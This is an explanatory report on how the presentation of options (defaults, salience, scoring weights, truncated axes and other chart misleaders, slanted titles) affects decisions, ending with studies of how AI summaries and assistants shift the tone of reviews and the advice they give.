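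There is no agreed number of attributes to show on a page. *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* varied the number of quality measures and concluded that people's characteristics and skills mattered more than the number. People often say they want more information than they can use, as Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett noted in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, so asking them won't settle it either. Removing a row because it is the same for every option, or because nobody needs it to choose, is safer than removing one because the table looks long. The office's error row is the same for A and B, but the manager needs it to judge C.

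### What stands out and what comes first

People tend to choose the option they look at longer. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes an experiment by Ian Krajbich and colleagues in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. They more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had given both the same rating.

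Krajbich and colleagues explain this with a model in which a running tally moves between two thresholds, one for each snack. The tally moves randomly but tends to drift towards the snack with the higher rating. Looking at a snack shifts the drift in its favour, and the person chooses the snack whose threshold the tally reaches first. Extra looking time should therefore matter most when two options are almost equally attractive.

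People may also look longer at things they already prefer. To test whether looking itself affects choice, researchers have controlled how long each item stays on the screen. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review, reports that people were 6% to 11% more likely to choose an item they had seen for 900 milliseconds than one they had seen for 300. This is good evidence that looking affects choice, but people may also look at options after they have decided, which Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) examine in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*.

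A designer can influence, though not control, where people look by making one option brighter or larger than the rest. *Complex trade-offs in a dual-target visual search task* reports that when Milosavljevic and colleagues brightened one food in a display, people were more likely to look at it. This suggests that the choice depended partly on what first caught their attention.

Making an option stand out can have only a small effect. In one experiment in *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, 50 people chose between a healthier and a less healthy food. They chose the healthier one 53% of the time when it stood out, 50% when neither did, and 47% when the other did. Taste mattered far more. People chose the healthier food 71% of the time when they had rated it tastier and 29% when they had rated the other tastier. If the supplier prints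 C's column in a bright colour, it might sway a manager torn between B and C, but probably not one firmly against spending $3,000. Time pressure can make the effect stronger. The review reports that people in a hurry sometimes chose the product they liked least because of its bright packaging.

Order affects how much work people must do to find a good option. Hibbard, Slovic and colleagues randomly assigned 162 people to different displays of health plans. Peters and colleagues report that people more often chose a high-performing plan when the display grouped plans by price and ranked them by performance within each group. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making* found that, in China, disordered information roughly halved people's odds of correctly using a report on doctors' prescribing.

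But somebody has to decide what to sort by. Sorting the office table by hours puts C first, sorting by price puts A first, and sorting by errors leaves A and B tied. Hibbard and colleagues' display partly avoided this problem by keeping price and performance separate, so people could decide how much to spend before looking for the best plan at that price.

The health insurance website for Massachusetts made a similar change in 2009. It had shown 25 plans from six insurers at once. After the change, buyers first chose one of three coverage levels and then compared six standardised plans. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, report that buyers became more sensitive to costs and that some insurers' market shares changed by a factor of two. Because the website introduced tiers, shorter lists and standardised plans together, it is hard to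 tell which caused these effects.

### What is already selected

A *default* is the option people get if they don't choose another. Defaults can have much larger effects than colour. *Social Care Insurance* describes a study of a US pension scheme. After a year, 86% of employees who were enrolled automatically were taking part, compared with 49% of those who had to sign up. Employees could opt out or join at any time. Some people never get round to changing a default, and others may take it as a recommendation.

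Johnson and colleagues tested defaults and calculators in experiments modelled on the websites where Americans buy health insurance. Participants imagined a family of three with a given number of doctor visits and a given amount of other medical costs. They then had to find the cheapest plan for that family, once from a list of four plans and once from a list of eight. The yearly cost of a plan was

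12 × monthly premium + visits × copayment + the smaller of the deductible and the other medical costs

The copayment is a fee for each visit, and the deductible is the amount the family pays before the insurer contributes. Suppose the family makes nine visits and has $900 in other costs. A plan with a $300 monthly premium, a $20 copayment and a $500 deductible costs $3,600 + $180 + $500 = $4,280. A plan with a $350 monthly premium, a $10 copayment and a $100 deductible costs $4,200 + $90 + $100 = $4,390. The second plan costs more, even though its copayment and deductible are much lower.

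In the first experiment, people found the cheapest of four plans 42% of the time and the cheapest of eight 21% of the time. Guessing would give 25% and 12.5%, and the result for eight plans was not statistically different from chance. Paying people for correct answers didn't help. Later experiments included a calculator that showed each plan's yearly cost, and a comparison group of business students.

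| Group | Chose the cheapest plan | Average overspending |
|---|---|---|
| General participants, no calculator | 32% | $611 |
| General participants, with calculator | 47% | $364 |
| Business students | 73% | $126 |
| Business students who used Excel | 85% | $47 |

More than half the people with a calculator still chose a more expensive plan, even with the yearly cost on the screen. They did so partly because they gave a dollar of deductibles or other out-of-pocket costs more weight than a dollar of premiums. The calculator reduced this bias but did not remove it.

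In the final experiment, everyone received a short lesson on working out yearly costs. With the lesson alone, people overspent by $533 on average. Adding either a calculator or a default set to the cheapest plan improved their choices, and with both they overspent by $77. People didn't accept the default blindly, since 21% chose another plan and those who kept it still spent more than half as long on the choice as people who had no default.

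Participants seldom knew when they needed help. Those who had only the lesson rated their confidence at 7.6 out of 9, and in general confidence was almost unrelated to choosing correctly. A stronger financial incentive made people take 38% longer and feel more confident, but their choices were no better.

Johnson and colleagues multiplied the $456 difference in the final experiment by 20 million buyers to estimate savings of about $9 billion a year, though they urge caution. A good default was unusually easy to set in the experiments because the researchers had told everyone how much care the family would need, which a real website would have to predict. Real buyers also face the risk of an expensive illness, so some would reasonably pay extra for a low deductible. Participants may have done the same out of habit in the experiments, where it only cost them money.

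A default works equally well for a seller who preselects the most profitable plan, and a chatbot may similarly put a sponsored product first. A recommendation that people have to act on gives them more chance to notice and disagree than a default does. *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations in Health Insurance Marketplaces?* describes how people with Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, were more likely to switch plans after receiving letters that named a plan with lower prescription costs for them.

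### Merging the attributes into one score

The insurance calculator added only dollars, but a score for the office's options has to combine hours, dollars and errors, so the designer must first put them on the same scale. A common method gives the best value in each row 100 points and the worst 0, with the others in between.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for hours | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Points for cost | 100 | 50 | 0 |
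| Points for errors | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The designer then gives each row a weight, and the total score is the weighted average of the points. Suppose hours always get three times the weight of cost, and only the weight on errors changes.

| Weight on errors | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5 | 55 | 67.5 | C |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 60 | B and C tie |
| 30% | 47.5 | 65 | 52.5 | B |

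These weights imply prices that the manager might reject, even though the weights sound reasonable. Putting three times as much weight on hours as on cost values an hour of staff time at $112.50. At the tie, an error costs $250. Giving each row a third of the weight, which sounds neutral, implies $37.50 an hour and $250 an error. To value an hour at $45 and an error at $50, the manager would need weights of about 50% for hours, 42% for cost and 8% for errors. With those weights, B wins, as it did in the original calculation.

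The scale can also change which option scores highest. If the supplier adds D, with its 6 errors per 100, D becomes the worst option for errors and C's points in that row rise from 0 to 75. With a 30% weight on errors, C's total rises from 52.5 to 75 and overtakes B's 65, even though the weights and the details of B and C haven't changed. The decoy changes the totals through arithmetic alone, so this would happen even if the manager were immune to the attraction effect. A designer can prevent it by fixing the scale in advance, for example from 0 to 10 errors per 100, instead of basing it on the options shown.

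Traffic-light ratings have a similar problem with thresholds. If green means up to 2 errors per 100, B is green and C is amber. If green means up to 5, both are green, and a manager who reads only the colours won't see any trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Experiments on symbols have had mixed results. *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards* cites earlier evidence that tables with words or stars work better than tables of numbers. In the Chinese experiment, however, the odds of correctly identifying low-performing doctors were about 2.6 times as high with numbers as with stars. People identified high performers equally well with either format. Stars may be good enough for finding a few excellent options but too coarse for ruling out bad ones.

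A written overview can also make the points it omits harder to understand. Peters and colleagues describe a study by Greene and colleagues in which people compared a familiar type of health plan with an unfamiliar one. An introduction explaining the main differences improved understanding of the points it mentioned but reduced understanding of the others, especially among people with low numeracy. Similarly, an introduction that presents C as the fast option could make the manager less likely to notice the extra errors listed further down the page.

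Adding up a family's insurance bills saves people work without deciding anything for them, provided the estimates of their medical needs are sound. Adding errors to hours, however, requires a judgement about how much each matters. The office's page could leave that judgement to the manager by letting her enter her own values, as the interactive dashboard described earlier does. If she has no idea what an error costs, the page could show the break-even point between B and C, which is $25 an error when an hour is worth $45.

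## How can a chart mislead when its numbers are correct?

A company that sells option B could draw the accuracy of B (98%) and C (97%) as two bars on an axis that starts at 96%. B's bar would be twice as tall as C's, although both figures are correct and the axis is labelled. A *misleader* is a chart design choice, like this one, that makes readers draw a wrong conclusion from correct data. This one works because people see the shapes before they read the scale, and most know that a taller bar means a larger amount.

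### Why people read some shapes more accurately than others

A chart shows numbers as positions, lengths, angles or areas, and readers have to estimate the numbers from what they see. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill tested how well people do this, an ability they called *graphical perception*. *Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes their two main experiments, one comparing pie charts with bar charts and the other comparing grouped bars with stacked ones. Cleveland and McGill then proposed a ranking of visual features by how accurately people read them. *Let's Get Vysical* (2023) lists the ranking, from most to least accurate, as position on a common scale, position on separate but identical scales, length, direction, angle, slope, area, volume, shading and colour saturation. The two experiments covered only position, length and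 angle, so the lower part of the ranking had less direct support.

Readers can compare bars that share a baseline by looking at where the tops fall on one scale, but they have to judge each length separately when the bars start at different heights. People did better with the shared baseline, and Long and Kay (2024) report in *To Cut or Not To Cut?* that Cleveland and McGill thought the two arrangements called for different visual strategies.

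Areas are harder because they don't look as large as they are. Psychologists often describe this with Stevens' power law:

perceived size = *k* × (actual size)^*β*

A line twice as long looks about twice as long, but a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large, based on a common estimate of 0.7 for the exponent relating perceived area to actual area. Sizes are also harder to judge in drawings with depth, because perspective enlarges whatever seems closer.

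Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the experiments online in 2010, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), which criticizes this kind of research, accepts that the order largely held. But *Let's Gamble* cites experiments in which people read pie charts as accurately as bars. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) points out that axes and gridlines make heights easier to estimate, so some of the advantage of bars may come from the scale beside them. The best design also depends on the task. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) argues that researchers should look at differences between individuals as well as averages. The order is a good default when readers need accurate values, but it won't hold for every reader or every question.

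### How much a shortened axis exaggerates

Edward Tufte, who wrote several influential books on statistical graphics, argued for what he called graphical integrity. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, describe this as the principle that proportions on the page should match proportions in the data. Tufte measured departures from it with the *lie factor*:

lie factor = relative change in the graphic ÷ relative change in the data

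An accurate graphic has a lie factor of 1. On the axis that starts at 96%, B's bar is 2 units tall and C's is 1.

- *In the graphic:* going from B to C, the height falls by 1/2, or 50%.
- *In the data:* accuracy falls by 1/98, or about 1.02%.
- *Lie factor:* 50 ÷ 1.02 = 49.

If the comparison goes from C to B instead, the height rises by 100% and accuracy by about 1.03%, so the lie factor is 97. The same chart has two lie factors, depending on which bar is taken first. For any bar chart with a shortened axis, the second value cancels out and the formula reduces to *x*/(*x* − *b*), where *x* is the first value and *b* is where the axis starts. With B as the first value, the lie factor is about 12 if the axis begins at 90% and about 2 if it begins at 50%.

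A designer can't use the lie factor to choose which quantity to draw. On an accuracy axis that starts at 95%, B's bar is 3 units tall and C's is 2. On a chart of errors per 100 forms that starts at zero, B's bar is 2 units tall and C's is 3. The bars are the same pair in the opposite order, so the manager could get an equally strong impression from either chart, even though the lie factor is about 33 for the first and 1 for the second.

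### Do warnings correct the impression?

Starting a chart's vertical axis above zero makes differences seem larger, even to people who read the numbers correctly. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, asked 40 people to rate from 1 to 5 how large or rapid the changes were in 48 bar and line charts. The axes started at 0, 25% or 50%. Ratings rose with each higher starting point, by an average of 0.36 points when the axis started at 25% instead of zero. The researchers had expected a stronger effect in bar charts than in line charts, but found no significant difference.

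In a second experiment, with 32 people, some bars had a visible break or faded out at the bottom to show that part of the scale was missing. Neither design reliably reduced the exaggeration. In a third, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before they rated each chart. Starting the axis higher didn't make them overestimate the difference more, but they still rated the difference as more severe.

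The groups were small, although each person rated dozens of charts. The charts also had no subject matter, so participants had to judge whether a difference was important almost entirely from the picture. A manager who knows how an error would affect her office might be harder to sway.

Explaining to people how a shortened axis misleads helps only a little. In Yang, Restrepo and colleagues (2021), *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, an explanation just before the ratings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Across the five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was shortened. Random variation alone would put roughly half of people in that group, so the figure overstates how many were affected, but the effect was still widespread. Graph literacy did not predict how strongly someone was affected. PhD students in quantitative fields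 and in the humanities were both susceptible, though the quantitative students were slightly more resistant when nobody had warned them.

Long and Kay found that shortened axes had little or no effect on how well people compared bars or estimated differences, which agrees with Correll and colleagues' third experiment. People can usually read a shortened axis, but it changes how large the difference seems, and a comprehension test would not measure that effect.

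### Should every axis start at zero?

Starting an axis at zero can hide a difference that matters. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperatures with an axis that starts at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes decades of warming look like a flat line. Zero on that scale is arbitrary, and a change of one or two degrees can have serious consequences. An axis that starts at zero can also hide changes in share prices, where a small percentage change can mean a large gain or loss.

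The office has the same problem. If a bar for 100% accuracy is 10 cm tall, B's bar is 98 mm and C's is 97 mm. The taller two bars are, the more they must differ for people to notice, so people could easily overlook 1 mm between bars this tall. That 1 mm represents 12 errors a year, which cost $600 if each error costs $50. The manager might conclude that B and C are equally accurate, even though the chart has a lie factor of 1.

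Experts disagree about when a designer may start a chart's axis above zero. Alberto Cairo, who writes about charts in journalism, advises starting at zero when height or length shows the value, but not necessarily for line charts. The data journalist Chad Skelton thinks most line charts should start at zero too, unless zero is arbitrary or a small change is important. Correll and colleagues' results weaken the case for treating line charts differently, because starting the axis above zero exaggerated differences about equally in bar and line charts. They conclude that no starting point is neutral and that designers must decide how large a difference ought to look.

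That decision needs a benchmark, and the psychologist Jessica Witt used the normal variation in the data. She found that people most accurately judged whether an effect was small or large when the axis spanned 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values are spread). For the office, money is a more useful benchmark. If an error costs $50, a chart of yearly error costs would show $1,200 for B and $1,800 for C, and the manager could compare the extra $600 with what C saves in staff time.

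If nobody knows what an error costs, the designer can draw each accuracy bar inside a frame that reaches 100%. The manager would see gaps of 2 mm and 3 mm above the bars, which are easier to tell apart than bars of 98 mm and 97 mm. Cleveland and McGill recommended framed rectangles for the same reason. On a screen, a chart can also switch between the full axis and a close-up. Ritchie and colleagues found that showing people the full axis as well as the close-up reduced the exaggeration in some conditions.

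### Other misleaders and the conclusions they invite

Shortening an axis is only one of many ways a chart can mislead. *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 1,143 charts that people online had labelled as misleading. Lo and colleagues found 74 different problems in these charts, most often with the axes. The collection contains only charts that somebody had noticed were misleading, so it probably under-represents subtler problems.

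Rho and colleagues tested 14 misleaders on 68 US undergraduates. Each student answered questions about 56 misleading charts and 56 ordinary charts of the same data. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer from the ordinary chart divided by the odds from the misleading one. The last column converts it into a percentage, assuming 80% of people would answer correctly from the ordinary chart.

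| Misleader | Wrong conclusion | Odds ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular time steps, line chart | The pace of change was different | 15.4 | 21% |
| Inverted axis, line chart | A rise was a fall | 7.1 | 36% |
| Two vertical axes, line chart | Heights or crossings are comparable | 6.3 | 39% |
| 3D pie chart | The nearest slice is larger | 4.2 | 49% |
| 3D bar chart | Bars reach different values | 1.8 | 69% |
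| Shortened axis, line chart | A small change was large | 1.5 | 73% |
| Shortened axis, bar chart | A small difference is large | 1.4 | 74% |

The ranking partly reflects how the researchers asked the questions. For shortened axes, students typed an estimate, and the researchers accepted a range of answers. For most other misleading features, students picked from a list that included the wrong answer the feature suggested. The researchers also told students to work quickly, as if scrolling through social media. The experiment is good evidence that inverted axes and irregular time steps cause serious misreading, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

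*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes charts that exaggerate a message from charts that reverse it. A shortened axis, quantities drawn as areas and a stretched line chart can all exaggerate the size of a difference, while an inverted axis can reverse its apparent direction. According to Ezera's (2016) summary for the chart software company Infogram, the study tested these four techniques on 330 people, and the resulting errors were large.

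In a well-known example of reversal, a 2014 Reuters chart of gun murders in Florida had zero at the top of its vertical axis. As a result, the line went down when murders rose after the state passed its "stand your ground" law.

*Two vertical axes* let a designer make two lines cross almost anywhere. Suppose a line chart shows the office's hours falling from 120 to 80 to 40 on a left-hand axis from 0 to 120, and the added cost rising from $0 to $1,500 to $3,000 on a right-hand axis. If the right-hand axis runs from $0 to $3,000, the lines cross just after B, and the manager may think that costs outweigh savings from there on. If it runs from $0 to $12,000, the lines never cross. Hours and dollars have no common scale until someone puts a dollar value on an hour, so the crossing doesn't show where costs begin to outweigh savings.

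*Area scaling* can exaggerate a difference even when the heights are right. C handles three times as many forms an hour as A. If the designer shows this by making a picture of a machine three times as tall without changing its shape, the picture also becomes three times as wide and covers nine times the area. The encyclopedia article *Misleading graph* illustrates this problem. With an exponent of 0.7 in Stevens' law, the larger machine would look about 4.7 times as big. In Rho and colleagues' experiment, replacing bars with pictures did not significantly affect accuracy, perhaps because students could still read the axis.

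In a *stacked chart*, only the bottom segments share a common baseline. For example, a chart might stack each option's yearly staff cost, added cost and error cost, with an hour valued at $45 and an error at $50.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time (bottom) | $5,400 | $3,600 | $1,800 |
| Added cost (middle) | $0 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Errors (top) | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Total | $6,600 | $6,300 | $6,600 |

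The bars for A and C end at the same height, so the manager could easily miss that C's top segment is 50% longer. The chart works well for comparing totals, but she would need a separate row of bars to compare errors.

*Selected time ranges* can reverse a trend without changing the axis. If C made 12, 7, 8 and 9 errors in the four quarters of its first year, errors fell by 25% from the first quarter to the last. A chart that starts in the second quarter shows them rising by 29%. Neither range is obviously right, because the first quarter may include mistakes staff made while learning. Showing all four quarters with a note about the training period would let the manager judge for herself.

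### When the title tells a different story

A title can steer readers even when nothing in the chart's design is misleading. In Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, people saw a chart of Syrian refugees in several countries. The United States had accepted the third-largest number of refugees but the fewest relative to its population. Both titles used for the chart were true, but the one comparing total numbers made the country look generous, and the one comparing numbers relative to population made it look ungenerous. A second chart showed the US military budget, which had risen in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy.

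Each of the 104 participants saw both charts, each with one title. When they later wrote down the main messages from memory, 101 of the messages took a side and almost as many took no side. Of the 101 that took a side, 77 took the same side as the title. A third of participants said they couldn't remember either title, but many of them had already given a title's content as the chart's main message. At least 80% judged the information neutral, often because it consisted of statistics. The titles had no significant effect on participants' opinions about refugees or military spending, which is unsurprising for one chart on a familiar political issue.

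A follow-up, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019), used charts that gave less support to their titles. One group of 100 people saw the data supporting the title in faint dotted grey, while the opposing data stood out. Another 100 saw charts without the supporting data.

| Main message people recalled | Title's data faint | Title's data missing |
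|---|---|---|
| General topic only | 53% | 47% |
| Matched the title | 34% | 32% |
| Matched the chart | 14% | 21% |

People still remembered the title's message more often than the chart's, although titles had less influence than in the first study, in which 65% of messages reflected the title. Between 72% and 87% of people called the information neutral. Even when the chart contained none of the data behind the title, people rated the title appropriate in 60% of responses.

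Leaving out the title is not a good solution. Talking Charts, a set of guidelines from the University of Vienna, reports that people misread charts or described them only vaguely when titles and explanations were missing. Asking for a neutral title doesn't guarantee one either. In a separate experiment in the 2018 paper, people wrote titles for the same charts, and 30% of the titles they meant to be neutral favoured one side. Of those 62 slanted titles, 26 matched the writer's own opinion and 18 went against it, so personal bias explains only part of the problem.

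A chart of the office's options could truthfully be titled "C takes half the time of B" or "B makes fewer errors than C," but each title would leave out half the trade-off. "C saves 40 hours a year over B but costs $1,500 more and adds 12 errors" is longer, but it includes everything the manager has to weigh.

### Do misleading charts change decisions?

None of these experiments on misleading charts and titles tested how people choose between options. Cleveland and McGill, and Rho and colleagues, measured reading accuracy, while Pandey and colleagues measured how people interpreted a chart's message. Yang and colleagues, and Correll and colleagues, measured how large a difference seemed, and one of Correll's experiments also tested reading. Kong and colleagues measured recall, perceived bias and opinions. *Let's Gamble* measured choices, but it compared common chart designs rather than misleading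 ones. The tyre experiment described earlier comes closest, because participants said how much they would pay.

If an inverted axis makes the manager think that C produces fewer errors than B, careful arithmetic won't help because she will start with the wrong number. With a shortened axis, she will still know that C produces 12 extra errors a year, but the exaggerated difference may change how much she thinks each one matters. Like the wording "50% more errors", this could change her decision if the choice between B and C is close.

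## What do AI systems change when they present options?

If the manager asks an AI assistant to compare A, B and C, she may never see the supplier's charts. Most such assistants run on a *language model*, an AI system trained to produce text and often code, charts and web pages. The assistant then decides how to present the options, as a human designer otherwise would, and it can influence her choice even when nobody has told it to favour an option.

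| Step | How it could favour C |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | The assistant uses the supplier's website but not a forum where customers complain |
| Summarising | Fifty comments about mistakes become "occasional accuracy issues" |
| Selecting options | A drops off the list because keeping the present method isn't a product |
| Ordering | C comes first |
| Wording | C is "three times as fast" and "97% accurate" |
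| Drawing the chart or page | The bars show forms per hour, and C has the brightest button |

Bias that an AI system introduces at an early step is hard to remove later. If the system leaves option A off the list, for example, even a perfect chart will compare only B and C.

### Summaries that change the tone of a review

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often a summary changes the tone of the original. They had six language models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.4% of cases.

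The figure is an average over reviews and interviews, although UC San Diego's news release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives it as 26.5% of reviews. The results for individual models come from the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), and from figures that Alessa and colleagues later gave to peer reviewers.

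| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

These models are old and most are small, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest models. But they give no reason to assume that newer models avoid the problem, because Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the newest of the six, changed the tone more often than GPT-3.5 or either Llama model.

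The changes made some reviews more positive and others more negative. In the first version of the paper, which covers the first four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models made reviews more positive about as often as more negative (6.5% to 7.9% of summaries, compared with 7.3% to 8.1%). Phi-3 made them more negative over twice as often as more positive. Depending on the model, only 1.6% to 4% of summaries turned a positive review negative or a negative review positive.

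A summary can get a different sentiment label from the original review without distorting it. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps, price and design, then complained about its storage and battery and said she was returning it. The labelling model labelled her review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative, but a shopper who read only the summary would still have learned her verdict. A peer reviewer also pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method allows only one label.

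To test whether a changed tone affects shoppers, the San Diego researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. The phrase "32% more likely" in the news release confuses the two measures.

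The researchers picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a badly slanted summary can matter, not a typical one. If 4 summaries in 100 raised purchase intentions by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. But every shopper who looks at one of those four products may see the same slanted summary, so a few sellers could gain a lot.

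Telling Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and to preserve the tone of the text did not reduce how often it changed the tone of product reviews. The model changed the tone of 15.2% of reviews with the instruction and 14.5% without it.

### Summaries of many reviews

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) found that TripAdvisor's AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive in tone than the reviews themselves. It compared the summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 guest reviews, using software that scores tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels rated about 2.5 to 3 stars and for hotels with few reviews.

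Part of the gap may come from comparing one summary with an average of many reviews. If nine reviews score 0.9 and one scores −0.9, the average is 0.72. A fair summary would be that nearly everyone liked the hotel and one guest did not, and it could easily score above 0.72 because most of its words would be positive. This explanation works less well for hotels with 2.5 to 3 stars, where guests disagree and a fair summary should sound mixed. Quan and Shen also note that they studied only one platform and used only one scoring tool.

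The summaries also varied less in tone than the reviews did, so the hotels seemed more alike. Equal praise for two hotels hides the difference that someone choosing between them is looking for.

On Amazon, some of the slant may enter before a language model writes anything. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe how the site produces its summaries:

1. Software finds the keywords that reviews mention most often, such as "battery life".
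2. It judges whether each review that mentions a keyword is positive or negative about it.
3. A small language model turns the keywords and their overall ratings into a paragraph.

The software counts only reviews that mention a keyword. Fake reviews tend to repeat the same general praise, so they are more likely to be counted than real ones, which describe particular experiences. For example, a product might have 100 reviews, including 20 fake ones that all call it easy to use. If 20 of the 80 real buyers also mention ease of use and half of them complain about it, the software counts 40 reviews, of which half are fake and 30 are positive. The summary will be that customers find the product easy to use, although the real buyers who mention it are evenly split.

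Zhai and Ching could not identify every fake review, so they compared products likely to have them with products less likely to, such as items sold by Amazon itself. The products likelier to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than their star ratings would suggest. This pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more because sellers usually refund the reviewer's purchase. That supports the explanation that fake reviews made the summaries more positive, since some other difference between Amazon and outside sellers would probably affect expensive products too.

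After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of products more likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon worsened by around 10%. Other changes to the site could have contributed. If Zhai and Ching's explanation is right, a more accurate language model would not solve the problem, because it would more accurately reproduce the false consensus in the reviews.

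*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the booking site Trip.com in which AI summaries increased purchases. Users spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead. They responded better to summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read.

People may have bought more because the summaries helped them find a suitable hotel sooner, so the increase in purchases doesn't prove that the summaries misled anyone. Looking at more hotels could also improve their choices. But someone who reads fewer reviews is less likely to notice when a summary leaves out a complaint.

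### When an assistant chooses for the user

To recommend one of the office's options, an assistant has to assume how much time, money and errors matter, even if it never states those assumptions. If an error costs $50, recommending C over B makes sense only if an hour is worth more than $52.50, so it would be the wrong recommendation for a manager whose hour is worth $45.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used the same logic to find out what prices language models put on hotel features. They gave each model 240 pairs of rooms that differed in view, floor, price and other features, and told it to choose for a user who relied on it for every decision. From the choices, they estimated how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affected the model's selection. Dividing one by the other gives the implied *willingness to pay*:

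willingness to pay = effect of the feature ÷ effect of a one-dollar price cut

If a harbour view raises a room's chance of being chosen as much as a HK$400 discount does, the model's implicit value for the view is HK$400.

The three models in the main analysis, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generally put higher prices on the features than guests at a Hong Kong hotel did in an earlier study. Guests at one hotel can't represent every traveller, so Reusens and colleagues don't treat their answers as correct. But the comparison suggests that a user who gives no budget may get a more expensive recommendation than she would have chosen herself.

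The models recommended more expensive rooms when they read that the user had chosen expensive rooms before or that her employer was paying, and cheaper rooms when they read that she was a student on a tight budget. A good assistant should make such adjustments when the information is relevant. But a single expensive booking for a wedding could make later recommendations too expensive.

Smaller models did much worse. They consistently picked the first room listed, regardless of its features, and some of their choices implied a preference for higher prices. An office manager using such a model could get a different recommendation just by listing the options in a different order, and if she asked only once, she would have no reason to suspect this.

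AI summaries can also favor some parts of a text over others. Alessa and colleagues split each review or interview into thirds and compared them with its summary. In about 10% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning noticeably more than the middle. If a long review starts with praise and gets to the faults later, the summary may leave out the faults. However, the measure ignores the end of the text, and an opening can deserve more space if it contains the main point.

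### How the question changes the advice

People also frame the options themselves when they ask an assistant for advice. A patient can describe the same treatment as having a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the answer. It used 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each presented with four probabilities and several wordings. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether the user should go ahead.

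Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but reversed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore mostly made the advice more cautious.

The effect appeared in every model. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of cases, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing the wording, and they also found that loss wording made the action sound riskier and the advice more directive.

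Models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers repeated each question three times in a smaller test with three models. They also tried two ways of reducing the effect.

| Comparison | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Same wording, repeated | 7.1% |
| Gain and loss wording, everyday phrasing | 34.2% |
| Gain and loss wording, with an instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% |
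| Both probabilities stated in the question | 6.7% |

Stating both probabilities ("60% succeed and 40% do not") reduced the differences to about the level of chance variation and worked better than telling the model to correct for the framing. The answers became more consistent, but the experiment can't show that they became better, because most of the scenarios had no correct answer.

Some models seem to resist framing in simpler choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can also reason before answering, each changed about a third of their answers in Zhang and colleagues'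 test.

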